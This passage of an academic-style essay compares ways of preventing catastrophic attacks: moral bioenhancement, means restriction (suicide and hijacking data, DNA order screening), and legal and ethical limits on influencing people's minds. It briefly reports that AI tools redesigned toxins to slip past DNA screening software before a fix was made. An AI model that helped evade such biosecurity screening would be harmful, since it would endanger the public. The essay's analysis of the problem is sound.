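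The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield goes further in one respect, arguing in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, the authorities should administer it without telling the recipients. Crutchfield reasons that a compulsory programme is a public-health measure, and that a secret one would better serve the values of public-health ethics, including liberty, equality and autonomy. Another bioethicist, Zambrano, objected that a covert programme fails the conditions for restricting liberty for public health, and that it undermines autonomy more than an open one would. Crutchfield (2019), in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, rejects both objections. The argument for secrecy is conditional, so anyone who opposes compulsion can ignore it. Even for those who accept compulsion, secrecy has a practical drawback, because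 people cannot report the side effects of a treatment they do not know they are having.

### The freedom to do wrong

John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, has been the most persistent critic of these proposals. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argued that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are traditional methods such as upbringing and education, along with improving general cognitive ability. He also thinks that "there is no virtue in doing what you must," so goodness requires the freedom to choose evil.

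Persson and Savulescu reply with a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You consider the reasons and decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism never operates. You could not have decided wrongly, but you acted for the same reasons as a person without the mechanism, so it is hard to see why you deserve less praise. They say the same of someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing the door is locked.

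Harris (2016) responds in *Moral Blindness* that you can lose something without ever finding out, as when a government secretly cancels your passport and you never try to travel. His other example is a seriously ill man who keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case he needs it, not knowing that someone has replaced the pills with sugar.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The idle mechanism shows that a person can deserve praise without having had an alternative, and the passport shows that losing an alternative can still be a loss. Persson and Savulescu can accept that loss, since their main claim is that the suffering of murder victims outweighs it. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) thinks that critics such as Harris still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong should count for more than people behaving well. That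 is very hard to do when the wrong is the murder of millions. Vojin Rakić tries, arguing that compulsory enhancement would itself be a form of ultimate harm because it would take away something essential to being human, but murder also takes away its victims' freedom.

The objections about power are harder to answer. Harris points out that a machine able to judge intentions would have to think for itself, and might extend its own remit. It could decide, for example, that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer future children without them. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. However, they would put some acts beyond revision. If members were about to vote to permit the torture of innocent people, the machine would change their minds too, so the assembly would be supervising a machine that could alter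 its votes.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, argues that people can be unfree under the God Machine even if it acts only on immoral choices, because someone else holds power over them. This is true even if the machine never intervenes, since people can be in someone's power without that person ever using it. Sparrow grants that moral enhancement might in theory be justified despite the loss of freedom, but he thinks any technology for shaping behaviour is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* adds that people seem unable to give themselves or others deserved credit for not committing murder, because the machine works unnoticed and a man who has never killed anyone cannot tell whether this was his own doing.

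Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of retreating. In 2008 they wanted enhancement strong enough to *ensure* that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, but by 2016 they were writing about strengthening people's motivation to do what they believe is right. Harris overstates their attachment to the God Machine by joining a sentence endorsing bioenhancement to a separate remark about the machine. But he is right that more sympathy for others, though welcome, does not provide the guarantee against attack that their original argument required.

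### Who belongs to the residual?

Universal surveillance and universal enhancement are both ways of coping with not knowing who the attackers will be. The astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who they will be. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that the residual's membership can change, and that researchers should ask which experiences lead someone to join it. His own answer is the experience of totalitarianism. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a surveillance state might create more of the people it was built to stop. He proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged.

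The idea is plausible, but we cannot learn from a novel how common the effect is. Ćirković also uses "totalitarianism" for ideologies as well as regimes, which makes the claim hard to test. Bostrom's examples of groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons are al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Aum developed in a democracy, so it supports Ćirković's claim only if its beliefs count as totalitarian.

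The logarithmic reconstruction weakens both his warning and his remedy. If surveillance doubled a residual of 8,000, the risk would rise by only about 8 per cent, and halving the residual through deradicalization would cut the risk by the same amount. Ćirković replies in part that an attack probably requires some minimum number of people working together. If that minimum were 100, halving the residual would cut the risk by a larger but still modest 16 per cent.

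Nobody has yet destroyed a civilization, so researchers who want to understand the residual have to study people who did something similar on a smaller scale. Bostrom mentions malicious hackers, who attack cities' computer systems for money, ideology or curiosity, but he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. The motives he lists for using easy nukes also vary widely, and a programme that works against ideological hatred may do nothing for someone with delusions.

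Even with a good account of who joins the residual, its members would be hard to find. Suppose a test correctly identified 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else. Applied to 8 billion people, it would flag about 7,900 members of the residual and 80 million others, or roughly 10,000 innocent people for each potential attacker. Bostrom thinks that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To reach even that ratio, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. It would still miss about 80 members of the residual.

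## The case for restricting means and leaving motives alone

A lock keeps out burglars whatever their motives, and nobody has to identify them first. This is a large advantage when a test for dangerous people would flag thousands of innocent people for each potential attacker. In the 1970s Ronald Clarke, a researcher at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began to build an approach to crime on this idea. He had studied young people who ran away from training schools and found that how a school was run explained the running away better than the runaways' personalities did.

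Clarke called the approach *situational crime prevention*. Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* gives his 1983 definition. In outline, it covers changes to the immediate setting of a specific kind of crime that make the crime harder to commit or seem riskier to offenders. He and Derek Cornish later listed 25 techniques. Most raise the effort or risk of a crime or reduce its rewards, but some reduce provocations or remove excuses, which comes closer to influencing people's minds.

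When Clarke (1980) wrote *Situational crime prevention*, most criminologists wanted to change offenders or the social conditions that produced them. The paper described the usual objection to locks and barriers, that they merely suppress an impulse that will come out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. Removing opportunities prevents some crimes altogether if opportunity helps to cause crime, but it just moves crime to another time or place if opportunity decides only when and where crime happens.

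### Near causes and far causes

For over twenty years, Clarke avoided calling opportunity a cause of crime because the social scientist Barbara Wootton had argued, as Rasmussen later did, that the search for causes has no natural end (Clarke, 2012, *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*). He eventually accepted a distinction drawn by his fellow criminologist Paul Ekblom between near causes of a burglary, such as an unlocked door, and far causes, such as the burglar's childhood. Near causes have stronger and more immediate effects, and researchers can trace how they work because fewer steps separate them from the crime.

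This replies to the claim that changing motives takes fewer resources than blocking attacks. Clarke also cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who warned criminologists that theories about causes nobody can change, such as a lack of maternal care, would be irrelevant to policy. But the reply is also about efficiency, so it gives no principled reason to stop at restricting means.

### What happened when household gas became safer

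The best-known evidence that removing a means can prevent an act altogether comes from suicide, where one might expect people to be motivated enough to find another way. In the 1950s the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. To save money, the industry began making gas from oil instead of coal, and it later switched to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. Neither change was meant to prevent suicide. Clarke reprints yearly figures for England and Wales that he and Pat Mayhew published in 1988. The last column here is the difference between the other two.

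| Year | All suicides | By household gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Between 1963 and 1975, suicides by gas fell by 2,345 and suicides by other methods rose by 324. Even if every one of those 324 people would otherwise have used gas, about six in seven of the deaths by gas had no replacement. Total suicides fell by 35 per cent. (Clarke gives that figure for 1958 to 1977, but his own table shows a fall of 26 per cent over the longer period.)

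The dates chosen affect how much displacement there seems to be. From 1958 to 1977, deaths by other methods rose by nearly half as much as gas deaths fell. But more than half of that rise came before 1963, when gas deaths had fallen by only about 10 per cent, so people switching from gas can explain only part of it.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups markedly. Kreitman did not think better psychiatric services or voluntary helplines could have produced this pattern. There is also evidence against the explanation that people had become happier. Unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicide fell, and *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) showed that suicides by other methods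 kept rising and falling with unemployment. The correlation between 1955 and 1980 was 0.88.

Scotland and the Netherlands are harder cases because their suicide rates rose after the gas became safer. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) compared them with England and Wales and concluded that an unrelated rise in other methods had hidden the benefit. They may be right, but a critic could read the same rise as displacement, and national totals do not show what any individual would have done.

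Later studies found a similar pattern to the English figures. Sri Lanka banned its most poisonous pesticides in stages, and Duleeka Knipe and colleagues reported in 2017 that its suicide rate had fallen by about 70 per cent between 1995 and 2015. People continued to poison themselves, but more of them survived. In 2013 Jane Pirkis and colleagues pooled studies of barriers at bridges and other places known for suicides. Deaths at those places fell by 86 per cent, while deaths from jumping nearby rose by 44 per cent. The nearby sites had far fewer deaths to begin with, so total deaths from jumping in those cities still fell by 28 per cent.

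### How often crime moves elsewhere

Crime shows a similar pattern. After West Germany began to enforce a helmet law, motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986, apparently because many thieves acted on impulse and a rider without a helmet now attracted attention. Car thefts rose by 18,000 up to 1983, then fell to about 6,000 above their starting level, while bicycle thefts ended below theirs.

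Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published the standard review in 2009. They found 102 evaluations of situational measures that checked for *displacement*, meaning crime moving elsewhere. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 574 separate checks in these evaluations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell outside the area or type of crime targeted, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. Where displacement did occur, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. In 2019 Anthony Braga and colleagues pooled 65 studies of policing concentrated on high-crime places and found that crime tended to fall slightly in the surrounding streets too.

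The 26 per cent figure is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it treats the percentages only as a general guide. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement in the next street or in similar crimes, so they would miss a burglar who took up fraud.

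In its 2022 briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, the European Union's crime prevention network (EUCPN) expects many offenders to give up when an easy target disappears. Clarke suggests that easy opportunities can even draw in people who had no inclination to offend. If so, reducing the chance of getting the means in the formula for expected attacks would also reduce the number of people who want to attack. This strengthens the case for means denial, but it also implies that restricting opportunities changes some people's motives.

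### Metal detectors and hijackers

American airports introduced metal detectors and searches of carry-on bags in early 1973. The economist William Landes estimated that without them there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings, mainly of American aircraft, over the next four years, on top of the 11 that took place. This is among the clearest successes of means denial, but few of the hijackers the screening stopped were terrorists. Of the 267 hijackings from American airports in one dataset covering 1947 to 1985, only five had a terrorist purpose. Many of the others were carried out by people who wanted to go to Cuba or collect a ransom.

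In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied transnational terrorism using quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988, and allowed for one type of attack replacing another. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. A University of Alabama article about Enders's work, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, describes other complicated attacks as replacing hijackings one for one.

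*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) separates hijackers by motive. After the 1973 measures, the rate of non-terrorist attempts fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall in terrorist attempts was not significant. This does not prove that terrorists ignore security, although people often cite it as proof. Converted into percentages, the estimated falls are about 63 per cent for non-terrorists and 47 per cent for terrorists. Because the data included only about 120 terrorist hijackings, the second figure could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two. The three policies also started within weeks of each other, so Dugan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the detectors from that of the extra police.

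They also found that attempts to divert aircraft to Cuba fell sharply after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Passengers who wanted to live in Cuba still wanted to, but hijacking a plane was no longer a good way to get there.

### How little anyone has measured

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, searched more than 20,000 studies for evaluations of measures against terrorism. Only seven studies fell within its scope and met a moderate standard of rigour, and several of those examined the same measures. Fortifying embassies showed no clear effect on attacks against diplomats, and military retaliation was followed by more terrorism in the short run.

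CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, reports the review's pooled figures on airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no significant change overall. These figures are weak evidence that the two effects nearly cancel out, because the studies used different periods and some counted deaths instead of attacks. Lum and colleagues describe the pooling as illustrative only.

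The research has grown since then but has not answered the question. Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, screened nearly 64,000 records and kept 70 studies of police, court and prison measures. Fourteen of these measured terrorist incidents, and only one measured displacement or diffusion. Marchment, Clemmow and Gill (2025), in *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*, planned a similar map of the evidence on barriers, searches and surveillance at crowded places, because nobody had brought it together. They think stronger protection for officials and soldiers has pushed attackers towards schools, bars and places of worship.

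Preventive measures are hard to evaluate, partly because nothing happens when they succeed. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, points out how difficult it is to show that an attack would have happened without the measure. Terrorist attacks are rare enough in most countries that a year without one is little evidence that a measure worked.

### When blocked attackers switch

Displacement can be partial in two ways. Some blocked attackers may give up, and those who continue may use a method that does less harm. Let *B* be the harm from the attacks that a measure blocks, *d* the share of blocked attackers who switch, and *r* the average harm of a replacement attack compared with a blocked one, counting failures as zero. Then

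harm prevented = *B* × (1 − *d* × *r*).

Suppose better searches at concert halls block 12 bombings of equal harm in the invented country. If half the bombers switch (*d* = 0.5) and their new attacks do half as much harm on average (*r* = 0.5), the searches prevent the harm of 9 bombings. If *d* × *r* equals 1, displacement is full and the searches prevent no harm overall, and if it is above 1, they increase total harm. Enders's one-for-one switch implies that *d* was close to 1, but we can't calculate *r* from a count of attacks, since a kidnapping and a hijacking may kill very different numbers of people.

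Offenders can switch more easily when a measure protects only some targets. Clarke recalls that Britain required steering locks only on new cars, and thieves moved to older ones. West Germany required them on all cars, and car theft fell at once and stayed lower. Switching also depends on the attacker's purpose. A hijacker who wants to reach Cuba has few alternatives to an aircraft, whereas a group that wants hostages and publicity has many.

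Impulsive people are less likely to switch to another method because the impulse may have passed before they find one. In 1978 Richard Seiden followed up 515 people whom police and others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. People who plan have more time to find an alternative. Marchment and colleagues describe Mark Domingo, who plotted to bomb a rally in California in 2019. He had decided against attacking a Jewish place of worship because the area was busy and had security cameras, but he kept looking for a target. Eric Rudolph, who bombed the Olympic park in Atlanta in 1996, watched the guards on earlier days and noticed that they stopped searching bags once the crowds grew. Both men used what they learned about security to choose a target or a time. Determined attackers may therefore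 pay more attention to locks and guards than impulsive ones do, and still attack.

Means denial is weakest when the means are ordinary. In 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice with a rented lorry. A city can put bollards around a promenade, but no country can do without lorries, and there will always be another street. Knowledge is harder still to restrict, because anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost and nobody can take it back. (AI companies now try to stop chatbots from giving out weapons information, which makes it harder to get without removing what is already public.)

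The same reasoning that seems to count against means denial favours it where the means are rare and the possible harm is enormous. Someone who cannot obtain a pandemic virus may drive a lorry into a crowd instead. That would be terrible for the victims, but *r* would be tiny, and the measure would have prevented nearly all the harm. However, a single gap in the restrictions may be enough for a catastrophe.

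### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are a good test of the case for restricting means. A customer sends a sequence online and the company posts back the molecules, which researchers use for vaccines, enzymes and much else. The same service could help someone assemble a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample of it. Many companies therefore compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it.

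American screening rules have relied on federal research funding. A White House framework of April 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Members of Congress have introduced bills to make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

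Voluntary screening of DNA orders has the same weakness as fitting steering locks only to new cars, because a blocked customer can try a company that does not check. Companies that do check can also miss dangerous orders. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 providers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, which then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) compares ordinary crime prevention to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The comparison fits DNA screening at least as well.

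### Where restricting means leads

DNA screening also shows how restricting things leads to checking people. The company has to ask who the customer is, because the same sequence may be going to a vaccine laboratory or to an attacker. European rules on chemicals that can be used in explosives go further and require sellers to report suspicious purchases. The more ordinary the item, the more people a government has to check, and the more it has to rely on signs of what they intend. For something as common as glass or batteries, such checks would come close to the preventive policing that Bostrom describes, and would control much of people's lives.

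Few supporters of means denial propose relying on it alone. The Police Foundation credits better security for much of the fall in burglary and car crime since the mid-1990s, but its framework also includes reducing people's propensity to offend. *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, a review of ten years of research, mentions the view that blocking attacks can allow time for work on root causes. If that is the plan, someone has to specify how much time is needed and what the work on causes will be, or the temporary controls will become permanent.

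For ordinary terrorism, better evidence could show how far means denial is enough. Governments usually introduce barriers or sales rules in some places before others. If they chose the order at random and researchers counted all attacks and deaths, not just those at protected sites, the results would give a combined estimate of *d* and *r*. Because attacks are rare, this would take many countries or many years. Court records could help sooner by showing what plotters did after their first plan failed. Means denial could not be enough if most turned to something equally deadly, but there would be less need to change anyone's beliefs if most gave up or did much less damage.

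Nobody can judge safeguards against a pandemic virus by waiting to see whether they fail. Testers would have to keep trying to get dangerous material from every supplier, including the small and foreign ones, and publish how often they succeeded. Even a low success rate would not prove safety, because a determined group can place many orders. If each disguised order had a 3 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, a group that placed 50 would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one.

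## The case for stopping at a person's own choice

The case for restricting access to the means of harm is largely practical, so a cheap and reliable way of changing minds would weaken it. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object to using it. They think the state may block a harmful act and may argue with the person who intends it, but may not adjust that person's mind as if it were just another cause of harm.

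### Mill and the poison seller

The case usually starts with the *harm principle*, John Stuart Mill's rule that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) added that even harm to others, or the probability of it, does not always justify interference.

Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crime. But he thought prevention was "far more liable to be abused" than punishment, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. Being free to rent a room, travel and talk in private, for example, makes it easier to plan a murder.

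Mill's example was the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, a government could rightly ban it, but people also have innocent uses for it. He therefore approved of warning labels, since any buyer would want to know that a substance is dangerous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Britain had required something similar for arsenic since 1851. A register hardly troubles an honest buyer, but makes it much harder to poison someone without getting caught. It would do less to stop the concert-hall bomber, who may not expect to survive.

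Mill also thought that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing" a crime may step in. He would have put special restrictions on a man convicted of drunken violence, but only on that man. He rejected limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, because this would inconvenience everyone on account of the few who drink too much. His objection comes close to rejecting Rose's population strategy, which came more than a century later.

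### Why the harm principle is not enough

Mill knew that nearly any conduct can be called harmful to society in the end. He answered that a "definite risk of damage" takes conduct out of the province of liberty, but that society should put up with injuries that are merely contingent. He gave no figure for how likely damage must be before the risk is definite.

Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million pupils in the invented country hold a belief that makes them ten times as likely as the others to want to bomb something. About 92 of the 1,000 would-be bombers will then hold it. An official can truthfully say that the belief raises the risk tenfold, and a civil libertarian can truthfully reply that 99.9 per cent of the people who hold it will never want to bomb anything. The harm principle doesn't settle which of these facts matters more.

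Mill met this problem in his own time. A temperance society, the United Kingdom Alliance, argued that the drink trade violated everyone's right to security by creating disorder. Mill called this a monstrous principle that would justify any violation of liberty. But drink does cause violence, so the Alliance was making a claim about harm, and Mill could not dismiss it by citing his own harm principle alone. In 1999 the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that such claims had become normal. Campaigners for restricting pornography, drugs or loitering now argued from harm, and so did their opponents, so the principle could no longer decide between them.

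Because the principle restricts power used *against* someone's will, it is also unclear whether it covers a method that changes the will without the person noticing. Mill would certainly have disliked such a method, since he wrote that state attempts to bias citizens' conclusions on disputed subjects are evil. But defending that view requires an argument about how a government should treat people who can think for themselves, in addition to one about harm.

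### Where responsibility stops

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two Oxford legal philosophers, made part of that argument in a 1959 book on causation in the law. They observed that when people trace responsibility for a harm, they usually stop at a free and deliberate act meant to bring it about. Honoré gives an example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law* (2005). A doctor negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result later commits a murder. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, but we don't hold the doctor responsible for the murder.

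English courts reason in much the same way. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who then injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. According to WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the judges held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug. Ordinary people seem to share this intuition. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* finds support in experimental psychology for the weight that Hart and Honoré put on choice.

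Rasmussen thought that the search for causes has no natural end. Hart and Honoré could agree and still say that the search for someone to hold responsible often has one. The bomber's teacher and the owner of the closed factory are among the causes of the bombing, but neither carried it out, and a government may not treat them as if they had.

However, a limit on blame does not by itself set a limit on prevention. Honoré distinguishes using causes to predict events from using them to assign responsibility. A free choice may end the search for who is responsible, but an economist can still predict that closing the factory will lead to more bombings. Some critics of Hart and Honoré object that what makes a good explanation need not make a good rule for assigning responsibility. One can similarly object that a good rule for assigning responsibility need not be a good rule for prevention.

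Honoré's deeper reason for limiting responsibility is that people need to regard some outcomes as their own to have a sense of who they are. If a student's success in an exam belonged equally to every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible, it would no longer be the student's in particular. A government that saw its citizens' decisions only as the results of its own policies would leave them little to regard as their own.

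### Treating people and answering them

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), C. S. Lewis attacked the idea of treating offenders as patients. Reformers thought it barbarous to punish criminals on the grounds that they deserve it, and wanted to cure them instead. Lewis pointed out that the cure would be just as compulsory as the punishment. A sentence based on desert has a definite end, while a cure lasts until the experts say it is complete or the prisoner learns to fake it. Anybody may object that a deserved sentence is too harsh, but only other experts can criticize a cure.

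Lewis also warned that if crime is regarded as a disease, rulers can forcibly cure any state of mind they choose to call a disease. He imagined Christians disappearing into "Institutions for the Treatment of the Ideologically Unsound". He was writing about people who had already broken the law, but his argument applies even more strongly to people who have done nothing wrong. If only desert can justify compulsion, the state may not force them to change at all, because they deserve no punishment.

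The philosopher Herbert Morris developed the idea in 1968 by comparing a system of punishment with a system of therapy. He pointed out that therapists have no reason to wait for a crime, just as doctors have no reason to wait for a patient to collapse. Morris concluded that people have a right to punishment, which he derived from a right to be treated as persons who make choices. Peter Strawson described a similar contrast in everyday life. We can resent a man, argue with him and demand an explanation, or we can regard him as someone to manage, cure or train. We can take the second attitude towards anyone for a while, but Strawson thought it left no room for reasoning with them.

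These arguments have two weaknesses. First, Lewis compares a cruel and endless cure with a fairly decent punishment, but prisons can be worse than clinics. Second, if respect depends on the ability to choose, it is unclear what protects people who have less of that ability. Pomona College's *The right to punishment*, notes for a course on Morris, raises this objection about children and people with mental illnesses.

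### How early the law may act

A rule against interfering with choices has to specify when someone has made one. British law has several answers, and they reach further and further back from the attack:

| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder | Intent to kill, and an act "more than merely preparatory" | Life |
| Preparing terrorism | Intent to commit terrorism or help others commit it, and any conduct in preparation | Life |
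| Possessing an article for terrorism | Circumstances that give reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose | 15 years |
| Collecting information | That the material is likely to be useful to a terrorist | 15 years |

The law of attempts gives people a long time to change their minds. In 1991 the Court of Appeal quashed the attempted robbery conviction of a man who had not yet entered the post office when police caught him. He was about a yard from the door, with an imitation gun and a threatening note.

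The philosopher Antony Duff thinks the law should leave people room to choose because it should treat them as responsible agents. Someone who intends a crime can still decide against it, and to convict him at that stage is to assume that he won't. Duff also objects to punishing people merely to deter others. As *Punishment and Crime* explains, he thinks this uses one person for the good of someone else, even if the benefits outweigh the harms. On his theory, a court calls an offender to account and tries to persuade him that he did wrong, but the offender remains free to disagree.

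Waiting until the bomber reaches the door would be reckless, though. In their 2014 book *Preventive Justice*, the lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that states have a duty to protect people from serious harm. They are more worried about offences that allow someone to be convicted for what he might do later, without proof that he had decided to do it. In *Rowe v Regina* (2007), the defendant had a handwritten notebook explaining how to build a mortar bomb and a coded list of potential targets, which is fairly good evidence of a decision. But the offence of collecting information requires no terrorist purpose. In 2009 the House of Lords held that a prisoner with schizophrenia who had collected bomb-making material to annoy his guards did not have a reasonable excuse.

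The offence of preparing terrorism fits the idea of stopping at a person's choice better, because a would-be bomber has made his decision and begun to act on it. But the offence covers "any conduct" in preparation, including buying a train ticket, so the case may rest almost entirely on proof of what he was thinking. The earlier the police intervene, the closer a conviction comes to punishing him for his thoughts alone.

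### Freedom of thought

Human-rights law contains the strictest form of this distinction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict speech and religious practice for reasons such as public safety, but not interfere with thought, even in an emergency.

*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the United Nations to set out what this right covers. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed four possible elements. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts or punish them for their thoughts, including intentions they have not acted on. Nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means. States may also have to provide conditions in which people can think freely, though some people he consulted feared that governments would use such a duty to justify propaganda.

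Shaheed describes three impermissible ways of altering thought. *Coercion* uses force or threats, which can include the loss of education, medical care or work. *Modification* changes the brain directly without free and informed consent, as Persson and Savulescu's God Machine would. *Manipulation* is harder to define, and Shaheed suggests considering consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. Ordinary persuasion is allowed, because the Covenant's drafters did not want to protect anyone from other people's arguments.

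In 2003, in one of the few decisions on the subject, the UN Human Rights Committee found that South Korea's "ideology conversion system" was coercive and violated the rights of Kang Yong-joo, a prisoner convicted of spying for the North. Kang had spent thirteen years in solitary confinement, in part because he would not renounce his supposed communist beliefs. The authorities offered better treatment and a better chance of parole to prisoners who did. Making his conditions and his hopes of release depend on what he believed was enough to count as coercion, whether or not anyone beat him.

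The right to freedom of thought is absolute, but it protects less than it seems to because its boundaries are uncertain. International law does not define "thought", and courts have mostly decided cases about freedom of thought under other rights. The Human Rights Committee accepts forced psychiatric treatment as a last resort to prevent serious harm, although drugs for delusions are meant to change what a person thinks. One contributor to Shaheed's inquiry said that such drugs restore freedom of thought, but a government could say the same about treating extremism.

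### Drawing the line

Together, these arguments suggest a limit on how a state may influence people, whatever it hopes to prevent. It may argue with a would-be attacker, show him evidence and remedy his grievances. It may also lock doors, and arrest him once he has begun to prepare an attack. It may not threaten him into changing his beliefs or condition them without his knowledge.

Two tests help in applying this. The first is whether the method would still work if the person knew what officials were doing and why. The second is whether he can refuse without losing something that others get with fewer conditions. A mentor who introduces himself honestly passes both tests if the person can send him away. A secret campaign to make an ideology seem disgusting probably fails the first, and the Korean system failed the second.

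This stopping point depends little on how close an intervention is to the attack. It permits a jobs programme, which acts decades earlier, and forbids the God Machine, which acts in the last second. However, it has at least three problems.

### Children

Mill argued that society had "absolute power" over people throughout their childhood, so it has no excuse for coercing them as adults. An official could accept this argument and do all the conditioning before pupils turn eighteen.

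Mill tried to prevent that by separating compulsory education from state control. He thought the government should make sure every child learns but should run few schools itself, because a general state education moulds people to be alike and creates "a despotism over the mind". He wanted examinations on religion and politics to test only whether pupils know what others believe and why. A teacher following this model would explain the claims of the bomber's ideology, the reasons people give for them and the objections, but would not mark pupils on whether they rejected it.

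Neutrality is attractive, but no school can be neutral about everything. A teacher who presents the case for blowing up concert halls as one respectable view among several has failed the students. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested a looser standard, that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices that children will later be entitled to make for themselves. Teaching a child that murder is wrong, and why, seems compatible with this, while drilling in loyalty to the government does not. Shaheed points out that children's minds are especially easy to shape, which is a reason to protect them more, but also why anyone interested in prevention would want to start with them. The line is weakest here because the usual test of consent does not work for young children.

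### Redress that only pacifies

Suppose a government ends discrimination in the bomber's home town only because its analysts expect this to reduce bombings. It has not coerced or deceived anyone, and the residents are better off. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions, partly to draw workers away from socialism, which he was also suppressing by law. The insurance was still useful, and in 1890 the Social Democrats won more votes than any other party.

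The motive still matters, because it affects what the government does next. If grievances count only as causes of violence, an equally mistreated but peaceful town gets nothing, and people elsewhere may conclude that violence works. The government would also have no reason to avoid a sham inquiry if it calmed people just as well at lower cost. Answering a complaint requires finding out whether it is justified. So the line can permit redress whatever the motive, but respect for the people who complain requires the government to judge their claims on their merits and to keep its promises after the danger has passed.

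### Beliefs that someone else implanted

Respecting a person's choice seems misplaced if a sect raised him from birth to kill. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, lists compulsion, incapacity and some kinds of ignorance among the conditions that can make blame inappropriate. The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a case discussed in a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), in which a man chose euthanasia in Belgium because of the terrible injuries a woman had inflicted on him. The court distinguished the case from Kennedy's because the man's decision resulted from his injuries and was not truly free.

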